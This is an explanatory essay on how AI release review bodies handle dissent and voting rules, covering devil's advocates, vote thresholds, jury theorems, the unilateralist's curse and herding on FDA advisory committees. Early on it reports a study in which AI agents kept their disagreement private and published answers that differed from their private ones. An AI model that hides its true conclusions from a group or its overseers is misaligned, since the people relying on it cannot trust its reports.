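Several AI advisers are not necessarily better than one. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions about things like income and reoffending, then saw those of a panel of AI systems and could revise their own. With three systems, people usually became more accurate, even if the systems disagreed. With five, they improved when four systems agreed and one dissented, but not when the panel was almost evenly split, which seems to have left them unsure which systems to follow.

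AI agents can also withhold disagreement when they discuss a question. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) divided documents among groups of agents and had each agent record a private answer as well as the one it published to the group. Discussion improved the answers less when agents kept their disagreement private. A developer that uses a group of AI agents to review a model should therefore look at each agent's separate conclusion as well as the answer they agreed on.

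An AI critic is still an assigned critic, and everyone in the meeting knows that. If Nemeth is right about why devil's advocates fail, reviewers may dismiss an AI critic just as easily. A developer that reviews its own model would usually also choose the AI critic and write its instructions, so it could make the criticism as mild as it liked.

### How far the experiments apply

Most of these experiments used students, lasted an hour or two and had low stakes. The students in Munich earned 9 euros each and a chance to win a music voucher. A reviewer who delays a major AI release may cost an employer a great deal of money and anger many colleagues. That pressure presumably makes it harder to dissent, and harder to admit that a dissenter has a point.

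There are exceptions. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested employees and managers, and *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Appeals court judges make real decisions, but their panels show only that judges' votes depend partly on who sits with them, not which votes were right.

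Hidden-profile experiments also give dissent an unusual advantage. Because researchers design the task so that most people start out wrong, changing the group's mind is usually an improvement. On a real review body, the first opinion may be right more often than not. A persuasive critic could then talk the members into rejecting a product that was fine, or waste weeks of their time on it. These experiments can't show how often that would happen.

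Disagreement has other drawbacks. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite studies that link conflict within teams to lower productivity and less satisfied members, although a little conflict may help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that it can make people withdraw from the task or the group. These effects matter more for a standing committee than for three students who meet only once.

### What an appointed critic needs

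A standing review body can't change its members for every case, so it will sometimes find that everyone seems to agree and have to appoint a critic. It should first check whether any member already has doubts. It could ask members to write down their views privately before the discussion, which is how the researchers in Munich found out who disagreed. If someone does have doubts, Nemeth's second experiment suggests asking that person to explain them, without calling him or her the devil's advocate.

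The critic needs access to the evidence, and this has some experimental support. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two studies in which one member of the minority had all the facts while the others had only some, and those groups were more likely to solve the hidden profile. Telling the group which member is the expert on which subject has also been tested, and it makes people more likely to bring up what only they know. For an AI release, access would presumably mean letting the critic see the full test results and run new tests instead of relying on the developer's summary, though no experiment here has tested that.

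The case for giving the critic plenty of time rests mostly on inference. The groups in Munich that disagreed talked for about ten minutes longer, but nobody made the other groups talk as long to see whether that would help. Nemeth's suggestion of several days comes from her judgment of what it takes to seriously consider that you are wrong. A critic who gets the file the night before can probably do little more than raise the obvious objections, which the applicant will already have prepared for.

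Critics also need protection, because their doubts can't help the group if they don't voice them. Experiments support milder forms of protection. Groups facing a hidden profile made better decisions when their leader invited contributions instead of steering the discussion, and when the group had a habit of criticism. Junior members in Lee's experiment felt safer when something else also challenged the senior members. None of these studies tested protecting a critic's job, pay or promotion. The case for doing so is a reasonable inference from how people behave when a boss can punish them, and the experience of engineers who objected to NASA launches supports it.

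Finally, the body could be required to answer the critic in writing before it approves a release. None of these experiments tested such a rule. The closest evidence comes from the appeals courts, where the majority knows that a colleague can publish a dissent. But judges also care about precedent and their reputations in ways that a product reviewer may not. A written reply could also backfire, since Nemeth's participants responded to a devil's advocate by thinking of more reasons to support their own view. To make that less likely, the body could require the reply to state which objections the members accept and what evidence would change their minds.

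## How many yes votes approval should need

The number of yes votes needed for approval determines whether a critic who persuades nobody can still stop a release. Requiring more yes votes lets through fewer unsafe products but holds back more safe ones. Both effects are easy to calculate if members judge separately and vote honestly. Real members often do neither, and some voting rules that look very safe in these calculations then protect people much less.

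### Seven members and one model

Suppose seven people review an AI model. Each votes yes with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe, and nobody's vote affects anyone else's. These hypothetical numbers describe a fairly competent reviewer.

If each of n members votes yes with probability p, the chance of exactly j yes votes is C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. A rule that needs k yes votes approves the model if j is k or more, so

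P(approval) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n

Under a simple majority, k is 4. There are 35 ways to pick four members out of seven, so an unsafe model gets exactly four yes votes with probability 35 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7³, or 9.7%. The chance of five, six or seven yes votes adds another 2.9%, so the total probability of approval is 12.6%.

| Yes votes needed | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Chance the model is safe after exactly this many yes votes |
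|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (majority) | 96.7% | 12.6% | 54% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 2.9% | 92% |
| 6 | 57.7% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 7 (unanimity) | 21.0% | 0.02% | 99.9% |

Raising the requirement from four yes votes to five prevents more than three-quarters of the false approvals, but holds back about 11 more of every 100 safe models. A further increase to seven prevents fewer than three more false approvals per 100 unsafe models and holds back another 64 of every 100 safe ones.

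The last column assumes that half of all models are safe. A yes vote is about 2.7 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one (0.8 / 0.3), and a no vote is about 0.29 times as likely (0.2 / 0.7). Five yes votes and two no votes therefore multiply the odds of safety by about 11, which raises the probability of safety from 50% to 92%.

If members must be 90% confident that a model is safe, approval should need five of the seven votes. If they need only 50% confidence, a majority is enough. The right number also depends on what developers submit. If nine in ten submitted models are safe, a model with four yes votes out of seven is 91% likely to be safe, so a majority meets even the 90% requirement.

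### Members who have already decided

The table shows approval rates when proponents who always vote yes, or critics who always vote no, replace two of the seven members. Each cell gives the share of safe models approved, then the share of unsafe models approved.

| Members | 4 votes needed | 5 votes needed | 7 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who judge the evidence | 96.7% / 12.6% | 85.2% / 2.9% | 21.0% / 0.02% |
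| Five, plus two who always say yes | 99.3% / 47.2% | 94.2% / 16.3% | 32.8% / 0.2% |
| Five, plus two who always say no | 73.7% / 3.1% | 32.8% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% |

Under majority rule, the two proponents raise the rate of false approvals from 12.6% to 47.2%, because approval then requires only two yes votes from the other five members. Requiring five yes votes in total removes most of this increase. At least three of the five members who still judge the evidence must then vote yes, so the result is the same as a majority vote without the proponents. This is still slightly worse than having all seven members judge the evidence.

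A body that includes the two critics and decides by majority approves 3.1% of unsafe models, about the same as a body of seven ordinary members that requires five yes votes. But it approves only 73.7% of safe models, compared with 85.2% for the body of ordinary members. Someone who wants a more cautious body would therefore do better to require more yes votes than to appoint people who refuse everything.

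Few real members are this rigid. A proponent who sometimes votes no would do less harm than these figures suggest.

### Larger bodies and shared evidence

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first jury theorem. If the members of a group judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. In the example, one reviewer approves 30% of unsafe models. A majority vote approves 21.6% with three reviewers, 12.6% with seven and 2.6% with 21.

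The theorem does not hold if the extra members are much less accurate. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and two newcomers are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right 79% of the time, so the expert would do better alone.

Shared evidence is a more serious problem for a review body than members copying each other. A secret ballot prevents copying, but it doesn't make members' errors independent, because people who read the same misleading report are likely to make the same mistake (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

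Suppose that for one unsafe model in five, the test results are misleading, and each member is as likely to vote yes as for a safe model. For the other four, each member votes yes with probability 0.175. A single reviewer still approves 30% of unsafe models on average, but the group does much worse than before:

| Yes votes needed | Unsafe models approved, independent errors | Unsafe models approved, shared test results |
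|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.6% | 21.0% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 17.2% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 4.2% |

The five-vote rule loses most of its advantage. Adding members hardly helps either, because even a huge majority-rule body would approve the 20% of unsafe models whose results are misleading. This matches a later jury theorem by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann. Under its assumptions, a very large group is right about as often as its shared evidence supports the right answer.

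Gathering more evidence may therefore help more than adding members. If each reviewer ran a separate test of the AI system, each would add new information, as when several doctors run different tests on the same patient. But something about the system might still make all the tests unreliable.

When members make the same errors, a unanimous vote can be less convincing than a divided one. Suppose pressure from above makes all seven members vote yes in 5% of cases, whether or not the model is safe. After seven yes votes, the model is then only 83% likely to be safe, but after six yes votes and one no, it is 99% likely to be safe, because the no vote rules out that pressure.

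*When Consensus Acquits* makes this argument about courts that may have been captured. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which by tradition acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. A review body could take the milder step of looking more closely at how a unanimous approval came about.

### One yes or every yes

Organisations can also spread a decision across people who never meet as a committee. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organisation's structure affects the combined result of individual mistakes, when people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared two extremes, a polyarchy, where any one of several people can approve a project, and a hierarchy, where every level must approve it.

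If either of two reviewers from the example can approve a release, they release 96% of safe models and 51% of unsafe ones. If both must agree, they release 64% of safe models and 9% of unsafe ones. Requiring only one yes vote therefore releases 32 more of every 100 safe models and 42 more of every 100 unsafe ones. It is better only if safe models are common enough, or false rejections harmful enough, to outweigh the extra unsafe releases.

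In the working paper that preceded the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions under which polyarchies do better were more plausible. But they were writing about economic projects in general. A firm that backs a bad project often bears much of the loss, while the harm from an unsafe AI model may fall mostly on other people, which makes a hierarchy more attractive.

A hierarchy also saves work, because the second reviewer sees only the models the first has passed, which is 55 in every 100 if half of all models are safe. Sah and Stiglitz later added committees to the comparison in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). They worked out the best size for each kind of organisation, and how many yes votes a committee should require, by weighing the two errors against the cost of more reviewing.

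A committee can choose a rule between the extremes of one vote and unanimity, which is often an advantage. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* found that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually somewhat inefficient. In the seven-member example, requiring one vote would approve 91.8% of unsafe models, and requiring seven would hold back 79% of safe ones. Most people would prefer to require five votes than to use either of these rules.

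### Voting as if everyone else has said yes

The figures for unanimity assume that each member votes according to his or her own belief. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why a sensible member might not. Its model is about juries that must be unanimous to convict, but it applies in the same way to a body that must be unanimous to approve.

Suppose one of the seven members has an unfavourable assessment of the model. Their vote changes the outcome only if the other six all vote yes, since otherwise the body rejects the model anyway. If those six voted honestly, there are six favourable assessments and one unfavourable one, which makes the model 99% likely to be safe. So a member who wants only what is best for the public should vote yes, despite their doubts.

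The trouble is that the other members can reason in the same way. If they all did, everyone would vote yes and the votes would carry no information. Feddersen and Pesendorfer therefore looked for an equilibrium, in which no member can do better by voting differently. Let s be the probability that a member with an unfavourable assessment votes yes anyway. Members then vote yes on a safe model with probability 0.8 + 0.2s, and on an unsafe one with probability 0.3 + 0.7s. If half of all models are safe and members need 50% confidence, a doubtful member is torn between the two votes when

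(0.2 / 0.7) × ((0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.3 + 0.7s))⁶ = 1

The first part is the weight of the member's own doubt, and the second is the weight of six yes votes that may be insincere. The solution is s ≈ 0.65, so members with doubts vote yes about 65% of the time.

Unanimity then approves 60.1% of safe models and 13.9% of unsafe ones. Honest majority voting approves 96.7% and 12.6%, so in this case unanimity is worse on both counts. Under unanimity, the share of unsafe models approved rises with the size of the body, from 9.2% with three members to 13.9% with seven and about 17% with a very large number.

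The effect is smaller for more cautious members. If they need 90% confidence, unanimity approves 32.4% of safe models and 0.6% of unsafe ones. Unanimity is still much stricter than majority rule, but it approves unsafe models more than 25 times as often as it would with honest voting (0.02%).

Feddersen points out in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that if jurors voted naively under unanimity, guilty defendants would almost always go free. In the example, naive reviewers would reject 79% of safe models. Strategic voting corrects some of that excess caution but also produces more false approvals than honest voting.

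A different voting rule can remove the reason to vote strategically. Under majority rule, a member's vote matters when the other six split three to three. The model is then 11% likely to be safe if the member's own assessment is doubtful, and 54% likely if it is favourable. A member who needs 50% confidence to approve should therefore vote no after a doubtful assessment and yes after a favourable one, which is also the honest way to vote. Requiring five yes votes has the same effect for members who need 90% confidence. In this example, the rule that makes the best use of honest votes also gives members no reason to vote dishonestly.

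People may not reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections, including that people care about the vote itself. Someone who wants to be sincere, or to look sincere, may vote no even when their vote won't change the outcome. This seems likely on a review body that records how each person voted, because a member who doubted a model but voted yes would find that hard to explain after an accident.

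### What people do in experiments

Laboratory groups show some of this behaviour. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people a problem like a jury's. Each person had private information about the right answer, and the groups decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of the people whose information pointed to innocence voted for the equivalent of conviction, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

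When members discuss a case before voting, they no longer have to guess what the others know. If all seven reviewers report their assessments truthfully and five are favourable, they all have the same evidence. If they also need the same level of confidence to approve a release, they will agree on the verdict, and it matters little whether the rule requires four votes or seven.

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, both in groups whose members all wanted the same thing and in groups whose members had conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different results, as theory predicted. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule. People tended to share their private information openly with the whole group.

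This is good evidence that a review body should talk before it votes, but the voting rule still matters. People in these experiments had simple clues they could share in a few words. An engineer with a vague worry about a model may not be able to explain it so easily. Members may also hide or exaggerate what they know when they stand to gain from the result. And if discussion takes time and effort, a group may stop talking as soon as it has enough votes, so requiring fewer votes can shorten the discussion.

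Economic theory supports that last point. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues modelled a committee that can keep collecting information before it decides. Voting rules closer to unanimity led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and impatient members did more harm under majority rule. The jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model cannot collect more information, so unanimity has no such benefit there. A strict rule therefore looks best when members who hold out can use the delay to order another test, and worst when they can only vote on the evidence they already have.

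### A single member's veto

Unanimity gives every member a veto, but a body can instead give a veto to one member and otherwise decide by majority. In the seven-member example, approval would then need that member's vote and at least three of the other six. With honest voting, this rule approves 78.6% of safe models and 7.7% of unsafe ones. Requiring any five votes is better, approving 85.2% of safe models and 2.9% of unsafe ones. Giving an ordinary member a veto is a poor safeguard because it gives one person's mistakes too much weight.

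A veto makes more sense for a member who judges much better than the rest. Suppose the member with the veto votes yes on 95% of safe models and only 10% of unsafe ones. The body would then approve 93.4% of safe models and 2.6% of unsafe ones. It would stop slightly more unsafe models than under the five-vote rule and approve many more safe ones. A specialist in biological weapons might judge this well when reviewing a model's ability to help make them, but is less likely to when reviewing its advice on mental health. A body could therefore limit each veto to the subject its holder knows best.

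A member with a veto can influence decisions without using it often. The other members may change the proposal, delay it or order more tests to avoid a refusal. That is useful if the member's concerns are about safety, but a veto gives the same influence to someone protecting a rival project.

The United Nations Security Council illustrates the harm vetoes can do. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block almost any important resolution, however many other members support it. In the council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new countries out of the UN. National interest explains many vetoes, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that some may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. Even if all five countries had the same goals,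 the one with the most pessimistic view of a resolution could stop it.

### When any one developer can release

Bostrom and colleagues were mainly concerned with the opposite case, in which one yes is enough. If seven developers can each build and release much the same model, the most optimistic of them decides whether the public gets it, even if each has a careful review body. With the example's numbers, at least one developer would release an unsafe model with probability 1 − 0.7⁷, or 91.8%.

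They call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of N people or organisations can take some action that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if its true value to the world is positive. Nobody knows that value. Each makes an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If a harmful action looks good to any one of them with probability p, the chance that somebody takes it is

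1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would wrongly act 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent wrongly acts rises to about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

Letting the highest estimate decide causes trouble in this model even though nobody is selfish, reckless or biased, because the highest of several estimates is usually too high. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that everyone else who could have bid thought the item was worth less.

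Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues' model suggests that such a mistake becomes more likely as more people have the opportunity to make it, even if they all mean well.

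The curse is worst when nobody can undo the action. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot get the copies back, whereas it can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers.

The curse is milder when developers share evidence. If the seven developers relied on the same test results, and those results were misleading for one unsafe model in five as before, the chance that at least one developer would release an unsafe model would fall from 92% to 79%. Shared mistakes weaken a committee because fewer members catch them, but they also make it less likely that one outlier will act alone.

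### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This could remove disagreements that arise only because people know different things. But sharing takes time, the parties may not know who the others are, and the information may be dangerous. For example, a developer that had found a way to make a weapon with its model could not safely send the details to six competitors. People can also know the same facts and still disagree.

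Another remedy is for each developer, without communicating with the others, to consider the case in which its own decision determines whether the model is released. This happens only if the other six have all decided against release. If they judged honestly, one favourable assessment against six unfavourable ones makes the odds about 690 to 1 against the model being safe. A developer should therefore demand much stronger evidence of safety than it would if nobody else could release the model.

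The same reasoning misleads the jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, but it makes them less cautious, because a juror whose vote matters knows that everyone else said yes. A developer becomes more cautious, because its release matters only if everyone else said no.

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much more cautious each agent should be as the number of agents who can act independently grows. They assumed that the values of possible actions and the errors in agents' estimates both follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. Real decisions rarely come with such precise numbers, and the calculation works only if the other agents follow it too. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could often apply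 it.

They also suggest that people defer to the group in what they do but not in what they believe, or "comply in action, defy in thought." In principle, even letting the tallest person decide would stop the most optimistic person from always getting their way. But it wouldn't catch the tallest person's errors, and nobody would accept it. A more practical rule is to follow existing laws and institutions where these prevent people from acting alone. National laws may only move the problem up a level, however, since the country with the most favourable view of a technology can still allow it.

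Where there is no suitable institution, people can create one. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its risks. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines for resuming the research.

The seven developers could also agree to follow a majority vote. They would then release 12.6% of unsafe models instead of 91.8%, and still release 96.7% of safe ones. If they couldn't hold a vote, each could try to predict how the others would have voted and act on that prediction. This helps less if they overestimate how much the others agree with them.

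It is less clear who should vote. A vote limited to those able to take the action may favour going ahead, since it leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. A company that decided not to build a dangerous kind of model would have no say over its release, and neither would the public, who may bear most of the harm. But a vote that includes everyone affected would be much harder to organise.

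A more basic objection is that people who defied the majority have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them probably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone tends to be beneficial, and notes that people often cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

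Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that the curse may have helped societies with too much deference to authority by offsetting some of that deference. But they think scientists now win prizes for originality and being first, so pressure to conform may no longer hold them back. AI developers also compete to be first, which suggests that the curse is a bigger danger for them than excessive deference.

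A voluntary agreement can fail if someone ignores it. If six of the seven developers follow the majority vote and the seventh releases whatever it judges to be safe, the chance that the public gets an unsafe model rises from 12.6% to 34.9%. Bostrom and colleagues discuss whether such a party should have a vote at all, since it would influence the others without giving up any freedom. Taking away its vote might encourage it to cooperate, but wouldn't stop it from releasing the model.

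## Voting in turn or all at once

The calculations for the seven reviewers assumed that nobody's vote affects anyone else's, which is hard to believe when members vote aloud, one after another. The FDA's drug committees switched from voting that way to voting simultaneously in 2007, which let researchers compare the two methods on real decisions.

### What the FDA changed

Under the old procedure, the chair picked a member to start, usually at one end of the table. That member gave their name, their vote and sometimes a reason, then passed the microphone on. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) reproduces a transcript from a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx. The chair started with a Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

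Urfalino and Costa (2010) explain in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* that, after the Vioxx scandal, critics suspected that the readiness of members of FDA advisory committees to agree with each other worked in the drug companies' favour. The committees began voting simultaneously around August 1, 2007. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives the official reasons. When members vote in turn, later voters might follow earlier ones, perhaps without realising it, especially in front of a passionate audience. Comments during the vote might also change how later members understand the question.

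Members now all vote at once after their discussion. They did this by raising their hands at first, and have used machines since 2009. Each member's name and vote go on the public record, and members can explain their choices.

The new procedure also made it harder for members to answer a different question from the one FDA had asked. Urfalino and Costa read the transcripts of 38 votes from the last two and a half years of the old system. In February 2005, a committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, but four of the 17 attached conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Without those four, the vote would have been 15 to 13 against the drug. This was the only one of the 38 results that conditional votes could have changed.

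### How a later voter comes to follow earlier ones

Reviewers can herd, meaning vote with earlier voters against their own assessment, even if they aren't timid. Suppose the seven reviewers now vote in turn. As before, each forms a favourable assessment of 80% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, half of all models are safe, and everyone needs 50% confidence that a model is safe to approve it.

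The first reviewer has only a private assessment to go on. Suppose it is favourable and the first reviewer votes yes. If the second reviewer's assessment is unfavourable, the model is 43% likely to be safe given both assessments, so the second reviewer votes no. If the second reviewer's assessment is favourable, the second reviewer votes yes. Either way, the others can tell from the vote what the second reviewer thought.

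If the first two reviewers vote yes and the third has doubts, the two favourable assessments and one unfavourable one put the odds that the model is safe at (0.8 / 0.3)² × (0.2 / 0.7), or about 2 to 1. That is a 67% probability, so the third reviewer sensibly votes yes. But a reviewer with no doubts would have done the same, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from this vote. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. The body approves the model 7 to 0 without using five of its seven assessments.

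A no vote has even more influence in this example. If the first reviewer votes no, a second reviewer with a favourable assessment is only 43% confident and also votes no. The other five do the same, so the first reviewer's vote is enough to reject the model.

| How the seven reviewers vote | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Share of votes that are unanimous | Chance the model is safe after a 7 to 0 approval |
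|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 96.7% | 12.6% | 14.6% | 99.9% |
| In turn | 76.2% | 11.6% | 81.5% | 87.7% |

Reviewers who vote in turn hold back 24 of every 100 safe models, compared with 3 when they vote all at once. Each reviewer makes the best use of what they know, but none takes into account that their vote also informs those who vote later.

In practice, assessments vary in strength, so a member who feels sure enough can vote differently from those who voted before. Committees also talk before they vote, which may reveal much of what members know that their votes alone would not show.

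### How much herding there was

Agreement alone doesn't prove herding, since a dozen experts may all vote for a drug because it is plainly good. Newham and Midjord used the 2007 change to separate herding from independent agreement. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Members were unanimous on 48% of the questions they voted on in turn and 29% of those they voted on simultaneously.

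Members can't follow one another when they vote simultaneously, so their votes help show how accurate their own assessments are and how much confidence they require. Newham and Midjord estimate that members' private information is misleading about 20% of the time, and that the average member needs to be 58% confident to vote yes. Given these estimates, the extra agreement under the old procedure and the order of the votes indicate how many members were following others.

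Their model has two types of member, one that ignores earlier votes and one that weighs them as evidence. About half of the panelists were the second type, so they would cast a herd vote, against their own assessment, if the earlier votes pointed strongly enough the other way. Usually the earlier votes didn't. When the researchers simulated the same committees voting in turn and all at once, about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, or roughly one per committee of 13. These votes raised the share of unanimous results on evenly balanced questions from 9% to 25%.

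Temporary members were more likely than regular members to weigh earlier votes (55% against 38%). A fuller version of the study, in *Essays on the Economics of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Newham, 2021), also finds that people at their first meeting were about 3 percentage points more likely to side with the majority so far when voting in turn. Perhaps regular members worry less about their reputations. Newham cites research finding that inexperienced stock analysts strayed less from the consensus forecast.

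Some members openly followed their colleagues. Urfalino and Costa report that at a 2003 meeting, one member thought the answer should be no but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far."

The estimate of one half is uncertain because it may include agreement that was not herding, if members already agreed by the end of the discussion for reasons the model leaves out. When Newham allowed members' shared starting belief to differ between meetings, the estimated share who weighed earlier votes fell to between 32% and 39%.

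*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers a panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. Herding would not predict this pattern, but the study left out unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete.

In Newham's model, simultaneous voting gives more accurate results for almost every size of committee. Voting in turn is marginally more accurate for committees of fewer than 12 if members are well informed and all of them weigh earlier votes correctly. In that case, the others can infer from a vote that breaks the run that somebody has strong contrary evidence. The FDA's decisions fit the general result. It approved 71% of drugs after a unanimous yes taken in turn, and 94% after a unanimous yes taken simultaneously. The simultaneous votes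 may have been more accurate, or the FDA may have trusted them more.

### Whether the discussion improved too

The FDA expected simultaneous voting to make votes more independent. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, argues that it mainly improved the discussion before the vote. Members know from the start whether they will vote in turn or all at once. When they vote in turn, those who vote later can learn from their colleagues' votes instead of asking questions. Simultaneous voting removes that option, which gives them a reason to ask questions during the discussion.

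The researchers examined 563 meetings and 1,091 voting questions from 1999 to 2016. Unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for differences in the questions, products and members. The researchers measured the range of each discussion with software that places words with similar meanings close together, then calculated how widely the meeting's words were spread. The spread increased after 2007. Members addressed 9.9% of questions to a named colleague, up from 8.0%, and speaking time became more even. Groups facing a hidden profile need this behaviour but often lack it.

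The researchers estimate that the broader discussion accounts for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. Discussion probably mattered a good deal, but their conclusion that it accounts for most of the fall is less certain. The estimated share is only just over half, and their estimate of the remaining effect, which includes any reduction in herding, is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or more than twice the effect of discussion.

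Members may also have talked more widely partly because FDA's guidance told chairs to encourage a robust discussion and ask for every member's views before the vote. The researchers also seem to have measured whole transcripts, including the explanations members give after a simultaneous vote. Those explanations could broaden the range of topics and even out speaking time without improving the discussion before the vote.

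The study then followed the drugs that a committee recommended and FDA approved. A boxed warning is the most serious warning FDA puts on a drug's label.

| What happened after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug had no boxed warning at first but received one later | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
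| Drug had a boxed warning and received a stronger one later | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Newer drugs have had less time for problems to emerge. When the researchers allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. The same figures show that FDA put a boxed warning on 53% of the later drugs from the start, compared with 39% of the earlier ones. The fall may therefore have occurred because many of the riskier drugs could no longer receive a first warning. The committees may have spotted those drugs' dangers in time, as the researchers believe, but FDA may also have become warier after Vioxx.

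Around 2007, Congress also capped conflict-of-interest waivers and strengthened FDA's power to require studies after approval. In Newham's data, members with waivers cast 24% of the votes taken in turn and 1% of the simultaneous ones, while temporary members' share rose from 25% to 41%. All the committees switched to simultaneous voting at the same time, so there were no unchanged committees to compare them with. The main results still held within three years of the change, under the same chairs, and on committees where at least three-quarters of the members had served both before and after it. This makes new members a less likely explanation.

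The study could not measure false rejections, but committees recommended 72% of drugs after the change, up from 67%. They don't appear to have avoided bad drugs just by rejecting more, though the later drugs may have been better.

### Why the votes stayed public

A secret ballot would also have stopped members from copying each other. The FDA rejected the idea in one sentence, saying that people should be able to understand each expert's opinion and know whose it is.

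Urfalino and Costa find a deeper reason in the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's 1791 distinction between two kinds of interest. Some voters, such as a person who has sold a vote to a stranger, gain or lose only if others learn how they voted. Secrecy protects the decision from that kind of interest because the buyer can't check. Other voters gain or lose from the result itself. A shareholder profits from an approval even if the ballot is secret, and secrecy only stops the public from noticing how shareholders vote. The FDA and its critics both worried about this second kind, so they favoured open votes.

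An employee who reviews an AI model for a developer may own shares in the company and also fear a manager's reaction to their vote. A secret ballot would ease that fear because the manager wouldn't know how the employee voted. But the shares would still give the employee a financial reason to vote yes, which is an argument for naming the voters.

Members' concern for their reputations can also either help or harm a committee's decisions. Mattozzi and Nakaguma, in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, model members who differ in competence and bias, care about their careers and can abstain. A biased expert who knows the right answer has more reason to give it when others can see the vote. But a member who knows little may vote with the others to look competent when it would be wiser to abstain.

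Public and secret votes can differ a lot. In the 1970s and 1980s, Italy's parliament voted openly and then secretly on bills that the government had made a matter of confidence, and the two results were sometimes very different. The difference shows that some members voted differently when others could see how they voted, but it doesn't show which vote was better for the country.

Secrecy also protects voters less than it seems to, because a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted. Urfalino and Costa found that 17 of the 38 votes they studied were unanimous.

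The FDA could avoid the problem by not holding votes. Robert Califf, then its commissioner, said in 2023 that the committees' purpose was "not to produce gladiator votes." Public Citizen urged the agency to keep the votes. If the Management Science study is right about why members ask questions, removing the vote might make the discussion worse, since members would no longer need to reach a verdict.

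### When a senior executive speaks first

Suppose a senior executive replaces one of the seven reviewers and votes first. The others believe the executive is a better judge than they are and would approve 95% of safe models but only 10% of unsafe ones. If the executive votes yes, a reviewer with doubts is still 73% confident that the model is safe, and votes yes. If the executive votes no, a reviewer with a favourable assessment is only 13% confident, and votes no. All six follow the executive either way, so the developer would get the same decision by asking the executive alone. If the executive is in fact determined to launch and would approve any model, and the others don't realise it, the body will approve every unsafe model.

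Nobody in this example is afraid of the executive. Fear would make matters worse.

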